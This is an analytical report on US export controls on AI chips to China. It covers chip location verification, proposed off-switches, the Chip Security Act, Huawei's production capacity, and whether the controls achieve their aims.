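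Ruling out China is fairly easy for a chip in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 19 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in China. A server just across the strait in Johor should easily reply in that time. Taipei is much harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds. IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide, with more of them near restricted countries.

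### What a quick reply proves

A quick reply proves that something holding the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment, but it doesn't show who owns or is using the chip. A developer in Shanghai could rent a chip in Johor, and the chip would still pass every location check.

The method also can't locate chips that are in a crate, in a warehouse or switched off. A smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen can keep it from replying, so regulators need a rule for chips that don't reply. Some chips stop replying only because they have failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults, so 500 that stopped replying in one month would stand out.

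An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make a signal in fibre travel faster than light does in fibre. Radio and laser links are faster, at close to 300 km per millisecond. In principle, a chip in Shanghai could use a direct link to reply to a landmark in Osaka in about 9 milliseconds and appear to be within 1,000 km of it, though building such a link would be difficult. The landmark could assume the higher speed, but IAPS found that more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are might then fail the test.

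A thief could also extract the key, leave it on a small computer in Johor and move the chip to China. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia's key storage is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Extracting a key may take specialised laboratory equipment, so governments are a more serious concern here than ordinary smugglers.

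### Tests on real chips

Researchers have built a basic version of the check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Two studies from 2026 give more detail on how accurate such checks might be.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) located chips that they had rented. They timed signals between a B200 and 169 devices of RIPE Atlas, a public network of internet measuring points, and discarded one impossible reading. The remaining readings placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from that device. An older V100 chip had no usable device that close, so they could place it only within 270 km.

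The number and position of the landmarks mattered a great deal. In another measurement, with only 30 landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the researchers could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. The false locations in that test were mostly cities such as Sydney and New York, which are much easier to rule out than a location just over the Chinese border, and nobody was trying to deceive the researchers.

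Tee and Happel tried to solve the problem of stolen keys by identifying each chip from tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many challenges before selling it. In a test on 24 rented H200s, with two challenges run ten times each, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

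This is promising but far from a working control. The researchers still have to show that fingerprints stay the same as chips age or heat up, and that they remain distinct across far more than 24 chips. The long run time is also a problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km.

The simpler check, which uses keys, would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. They think a system could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

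### Satellite positioning, seals and off-switches

Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, far more accurate than timing a chip's replies. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. They are also easy to fake. IAPS cites an experiment that did so for about $200. Satellite trackers are more useful during shipping, when chips can't answer messages. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

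A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a server or removed it from its rack. Seals are cheap and could make it harder to steal a key unnoticed. But someone has to inspect them, ordinary repairs break them, and a broken seal doesn't show where the chip went.

A stronger measure is to design chips that stop working properly without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which could block an essential part of it, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them.

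An off-switch would work even if the owner didn't respond, unlike a location check, because a smuggled chip would stop working once its licence expired. But it would do much more harm if it went wrong or was misused. A design fault could disable honest customers' chips, and whoever controlled the licences could threaten to shut down another country's data centres. An off-switch would also need new hardware, which would take years to design, and replacing the chips customers already have would take longer.

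### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built its own optional location software, which Reuters first reported in December 2025. Customers install a program that reports on their chips' power use, workload, temperature, memory, connections, settings and errors, according to PC Guide. The software estimates location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. It is about as accurate as looking up an IP address, which is often enough to identify the country.

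Customers see the results on a dashboard. Nvidia hosts the service, so it also receives the data. It has presented the software as a tool for managing data centres and has announced no arrangement to pass the data to BIS, though BIS could subpoena the data. Nvidia also said it would publish the source code and that the software can't control or switch off a chip.

Because the software is optional, it does little by itself to stop smuggling. A company that intends to send its servers to China won't install it. The software could still help an honest operator satisfy a lender or supplier, and Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to customers that don't use it.

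### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His bill would have required controlled chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill's enactment, and would have required exporters to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*).

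The March version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations among the options, so the mechanism doesn't have to be a timed reply. If the Commerce Department accepted signed statements from buyers, the Act would add little to what careful sellers already collect.

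Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A buyer with enough notice could bring in borrowed servers or set up dummy ones. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its own rules, since the quoted wording doesn't rule them out.

The Act had not become law by 9 December 2026, but it was close. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control bills. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that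 the bill includes all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then needed final votes in both chambers, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). It would also need the President's signature.

Negotiators were free to change the March terms. Besides location checks, the package includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal.

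The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's own software makes it hard to call a rough location check infeasible, but the association is right that nobody has tested one at scale against people trying to cheat.

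### China's back-door accusation

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a chip) in its H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered the following week in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would eventually become a target for hackers. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding app.

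The Chip Security Act could lead to something between the two, a location check in software that the owner is not allowed to refuse. Such a check can be much safer than a back door, because the chip only has to sign a number, not accept commands. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would extend identity checks that chips already perform and add no new weakness to the hardware. That seems right about the hardware but too optimistic about the whole system, because updates can contain mistakes and some data centres that are cut off from the internet for security would have to open a connection.

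Supporters can answer the privacy objection well if the landmark records only whether a chip is close enough. The check doesn't require data on how busy the chip is or what it is computing, so Nvidia's fuller reports are a poor model for a compulsory system. But even a minimal system would give its operator a fairly complete record of where foreign companies keep their AI chips and how many they have. An independent operator, or strict limits on what BIS may see, would reduce that concern.

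Foreign buyers may still be reluctant to buy chips that report to an American company or agency, and Huawei can use that in its sales pitch. The best response is to offer buyers something in return, since honest ones would otherwise take on another obligation for little benefit. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) says that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. For example, BIS could let a Malaysian company skip the licence it has needed since November 2026 if its chips verified their location and it separately disclosed its large customers.

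The Act would do least about chips already sold. Under the March wording, a chip already installed in Johor would need a security mechanism only if somebody moved it or transferred it to a new user or use. A software update could add the check to many existing chips, including H100s, but owners of smuggled chips in China have no reason to install it. Nvidia could stop future versions of its software from running on chips that fail the check. Owners could then keep using the old versions, which would still work but gradually lose support for new models.

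## Do the controls achieve their purpose?

The argument for the controls has four premises: the most advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, China cannot make or obtain as much of it as the United States, a lead in AI matters for security, and the benefits of the controls outweigh their drawbacks. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the controls as a policy about AI and its computing power more than about chips as such. Each premise is a matter of degree. For example, delaying Chinese developers by a year could justify serious drawbacks only if a year's lead decides something important.

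### Does leading AI need so much computing power?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that a shortage of computing power was holding China back in AI, according to a transcript that leaked in July. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports his view that China is six to 18 months behind and that a lack of talent is not the main reason. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), gives the lag as 12 to 18 months. It puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what its American rivals had. Liang thought that even the gap in talent came from the shortage, because researchers with few chips run few experiments.

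The transcript needs some caution. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) warned that software had transcribed the recording and that numbers might be wrong, though *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that investors in DeepSeek had confirmed the content. Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to blame his chips rather than his staff. But other companies' behaviour supports his account. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded its supply.

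The main objection to the claim that the controls work comes from DeepSeek's models. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 in early 2025 at a fraction of the computing cost, which encouraged people who thought efficient design had made the controls pointless. Later Chinese models strengthened their case. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators call frontier-class, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, about a quarter of the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training.

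These figures cover only the final run, which Cunningham thinks may be a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. The rest goes to experiments, failed designs and later training. American labs can also copy efficient methods, and a lab with more chips can do more with those methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) makes this argument and adds that developers also need computing power to discover the next efficient method.

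If the leading labs' computing power triples every year, a lab with a twentieth of it has what the leaders had about 2.7 years earlier. Liang put the lag at 18 months at most, so by this rough estimate DeepSeek was making up at least 15 months by other means. These probably include better design and published research, and perhaps distillation (training a model on another model's answers). OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation weakens the objection a little, since a developer can only copy a stronger model after someone has used the computing power to train it.

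Estimates of the present gap between Chinese and American AI depend on what is compared. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the models of China and the rich democracies "at parity" in August 2026, but gave the democracies a dominant position in chips and cloud computing. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the best closed models are American and some months ahead, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report suggesting that less access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap through 2027.

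Chinese developers have spent the four years of controls training largely on Nvidia chips, which they bought before the bans, bought in weakened versions, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. The fact that their models trail by only months is therefore poor evidence of what they could do under controls that blocked all these sources.

Computing power also matters after training. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still matter a great deal.

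### Can China make or obtain as much?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Within Epoch's error range, the share is at most 6%.

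Memory limits Huawei more than anything else at present. Epoch's estimate for 2026 divides like this:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stocks of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before BIS restricted its export in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost Huawei over $40 billion and raise its output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

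Satellite images provide a separate check on these production figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power its AI buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They put the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with an error range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (range 3% to 12%) of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

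Larger sites are on the way. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at its own data centre in the same region, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would roughly match Horinger's computing power and use half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has finished building and partly switched on a site that uses only Chinese chips, according to James's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026). A gigawatt is more than Colossus 2 uses, but China has plenty of electricity, so the site's power capacity doesn't show how many chips Z.ai has.

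The strongest evidence for Huawei's chips is their use in running models. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek disclosed that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample, users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and half received the first token of a reply within 277 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These are DeepSeek's own figures, and caching improved them because the system had already processed most of the input. They still show a commercial service running at good speed on Chinese hardware. The code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't given those up.

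Huawei's chips are harder to use for training models than for running them. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about three times the output of Huawei's Ascend 950DT when running models but eight to ten times when training them, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. DeepSeek failed to train one model, R2, on Huawei chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

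Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since reported success. It says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham tested the claim with a standard rule, which multiplies the parameters in use by the number of training tokens and by six:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ calculations

He found that 50,000 older Huawei chips could do this in about 33 days, so the claim is plausible, though nobody outside Meituan has confirmed it. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Training a model of Kimi K3's size would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. A Chinese lab can therefore train such a model, but it would take about ten times as long as an American lab with the same number of chips.

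So China can't make nearly as much computing power as the United States, but the evidence is weaker for the other part of the premise, that China can't obtain it either. If most of the 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, they would roughly equal Huawei's output for the year. Beijing did more than Washington to keep most of them out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

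Rented and smuggled chips narrow the gap further, though nobody has a firm total for the computing power Chinese companies can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, projects that if US policy is lenient, the computing power installed in the United States will peak at about seven times what Chinese firms can use, including their foreign and rented chips. That is far less than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output.

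Critics answer that these are snapshots of a fast-growing industry. Epoch tested this objection using generous assumptions about Chinese memory production in 2030. It estimated that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about two-thirds of what Nvidia makes today, which is still a lot of computing power. The premise holds until 2030 if it is about relative power, but less clearly if AI becomes dangerous at some fixed amount of computing.

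### Does a lead in AI matter for security?

The Chinese military uses American chips. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University found 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites evidence that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory has been getting restricted American chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the laboratory had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it has been on the Entity List since 1997. The supercomputers for which Cadence supplied design tools are another example of military use of American technology.

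In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama, an open model, to gather and process military intelligence. In 2025 it reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Papers and exhibitions are better evidence of what the army is interested in than of what works in the field.

All of these examples also support the opposing argument. Ninety-seven chips would fit in 13 servers. The Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, runs on a single good graphics card. Missiles and drones mostly carry small, older chips that the AI controls don't cover. The army could get 10,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei by taking only about 1% of this year's production. No realistic control on sales can keep that many chips from a government that can claim its factories' output first.

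Supporters of the controls can still argue that an army that borrows civilian models benefits from whatever the best civilian labs can do, and that those labs need tens of thousands of chips. Some military work also needs a lot of computing power. For example, a government might run thousands of copies of a model to look for flaws in foreign software. FDD (2025) therefore describes the aim as keeping chips from the army and also delaying and degrading China's ability to train and use frontier AI.

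How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI changes. If armed forces take five years to adopt a new system, a 12-month lead in the laboratory may never matter on the battlefield. The lead would matter much more if models could soon build their own successors without human help, since whoever did this first might then keep extending their lead. Rhodium Group's December study identifies this as the main disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and many China hawks expect such a turning point and think the United States has little time to use its advantage. Jensen Huang and others expect AI to keep improving in the ordinary way, in which case a lead of a few months would matter little.

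The hawks' second argument is about safety. They say that if the most advanced AI is dangerous enough for American labs to slow down, the labs can risk doing so only if China is slower as well. This gives people who worry more about accidents than about China a reason to support the controls. But the argument depends on American labs using the extra time for caution, and they could easily use it to compete with one another instead.

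The third premise is the hardest to test. The records show that the Chinese military wants AI and has used American chips, but not that a lead of any particular length would change the outcome of a conflict.

### Are the costs smaller than the gain?

Nvidia's lost sales are the most visible cost of the controls. In the quarter to July 2025, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. So far the lost sales haven't led Nvidia to cut research, which is the usual worry. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $12.9 billion two years later, because demand elsewhere grew so fast. Nvidia was also short of manufacturing capacity in 2026, so many of the chips it didn't sell to China went to other buyers. The loss would become more serious if demand elsewhere fell.

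Smaller firms and makers of chipmaking machines have less other business to offset lost sales in China. A 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost an average of $857 million in market value. The suppliers' profits and employment also fell. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites the study's conclusion that the controls are expensive for the American companies whose technology they are supposed to protect.

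Foreign competitors picked up some of the chip sales to China that American companies lost. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) reports a European Commission finding that American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36% while other countries sold more. When a foreign supplier replaces an American one, the United States loses the sale but China still gets the chips it needs. This happens much less with the best AI chips, which have no foreign equivalent.

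China has retaliated by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It had already barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips in 2023. Rare earths give China the most leverage. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* puts its share at about 60% of mining, more than 90% of refining and close to 90% of finished magnets. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House listed China's promise to address American shortages among the results, so Washington still had to negotiate for supplies.

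American chipmakers are also exposed, because more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from China, as does about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

The chip controls did not cause all of this. China cut its rare-earth exports in 2025 mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. It had also suspended such exports to Japan in 2010 over a collision at sea, according to *Chained to China* (2025) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. China would have this power even without chip controls, but the controls give it more occasions to use it. Each use gives the United States a reason to find other suppliers, though most new projects won't reach full scale before about 2035.

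Allies bear costs for a policy they didn't choose. In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of the sales of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, shortly after the Affiliates Rule threatened to put the company under American restrictions. The rule wasn't the only cause, because the Dutch government had its own complaints about Nexperia's management. After the takeover, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe warned they would run out of simple chips.

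During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses that history to question whether today's controls will be as powerful as their supporters expect. The Soviet economy was largely separate from the West's, while China trades with every country whose help the United States needs.

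The last drawback comes from using the controls in trade talks. To use a control as a bargaining chip, the government must be willing to lift it, which would end its security benefit. When Washington withdrew its 2025 letters on design software in return for magnets, it showed Beijing that cutting off magnets can get a control removed. Allies notice this too, and the Dutch government has less reason to accept losses for ASML if Washington might later trade away the same restriction.

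### What would have happened anyway?

China set out to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It created its national chip fund in 2014. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a September 2015 government roadmap that aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025. Much of the money that has since gone into SMIC and China's memory makers would probably have gone there even without an American ban.

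The controls sped up China's search for substitutes and brought in organisations that had not been fully committed to it, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. This is plausible, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. TrendForce expects domestic chips to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Their share would surely be smaller if Nvidia could sell freely, but the controls are not the only cause, because Beijing has also been turning Nvidia's chips away.

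TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, a widely quoted report of September 2026, claims more than its data can support. It describes a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings worked on a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of these 21 companies, 19 were close to the chip industry. The figures show where investors' money is going, but not whether the companies have solved the problems they are working on. Regulators decide which firms may list, and could have produced the same pattern by favouring such firms.

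Some of the controls help Huawei and others hold it back, which people who say the controls backfired often overlook. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei extra customers, but they don't help it much for now because it can already sell everything it makes. The controls on foundries, lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch. Without the controls, Huawei would have kept buying both, and its chips today would almost certainly be better and more plentiful.

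The argument that the controls backfired is stronger for software and over the longer run. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that Chinese firms now design their products for Chinese hardware and are building networking equipment and programming tools around it. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek's engineers are improving Huawei's software because DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They would have had little reason to do that if DeepSeek had enough Nvidia chips. Lifting the controls won't undo those improvements once the software works well.

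The effect on Chinese models is harder to isolate. American labs were ahead before the controls began, so the controls can't explain all of the lag that Liang described. Chinese developers would also have pursued efficient design to some extent however many chips they had, because it saves money. The controls probably lengthened the lag, because a developer short of chips runs fewer experiments, but nobody has shown by how much.

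### Four rival policies

Supporters of strict denial want to block all Chinese access to the best chips, including through licensed sales and rentals. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, argues that computing power is likely to decide the AI contest and that Huawei is falling further behind, partly because of the controls. On this view, each H200 sold to China gives up part of an advantage that the United States can't easily rebuild. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China develop better frontier models and that the licence conditions are hard to enforce.

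The second policy is to sell China older chips and keep the newest at home. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), Huang argues that sales around the world pay for research and attract talent, which keeps the United States at the centre of the industry. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's hold on him to that of the One Ring in Tolkien. He has an obvious interest in making this argument, but that doesn't affect whether it is right.

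Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of these two policies. The lenient policy would let Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. The strict policy would enforce the controls on rentals and smuggling and reverse the H200 licences. The table shows the computing power installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
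|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If Huang is completely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and lenient ones keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, but strict controls give a much larger lead until then. If he is wrong and production grows at the same rate either way, strict controls work much better. However, the scenarios leave out retaliation and stop in 2030, and Huang's argument is strongest after that, when a mature Chinese industry could sell to the rest of the world. Selling older chips keeps China dependent only if China buys them, which Beijing has mostly refused to allow.

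Supporters of narrower controls think the United States should join its allies in restricting fewer items and spend more on staying ahead. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants targeted restrictions alongside steady investment in research. This position conflicts less with strict denial than it seems to, because the government could both fund research and block chips. The main disagreement is over which items to stop controlling. A list confined to the newest AI chips, HBM and lithography machines would protect most of the American advantage that Epoch describes. It would also free many makers of ordinary equipment and software from the controls, though some of that equipment helps SMIC produce Huawei's chips.

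Few people in Washington want to remove the controls altogether. China's government does, and it calls them an abuse of national security that damages trade for everyone. The best American argument for removal is one Klement believes, that the controls cost a good deal and have failed to stop China's progress. He points partly to Huawei's launch of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip within about a year of the 2022 measures. But a phone chip is much smaller than an AI processor, and making some phone chips is far easier than making millions of AI processors for data centres.

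Lifting the controls might bring Nvidia less business than it hopes, because Beijing could keep limiting imports to protect Huawei. China would gain most from access to what it badly wants and can't yet make: South Korean memory, TSMC's production lines and ASML's best machines. With those, Huawei could overcome the shortages that now limit its output to a few per cent of Nvidia's.
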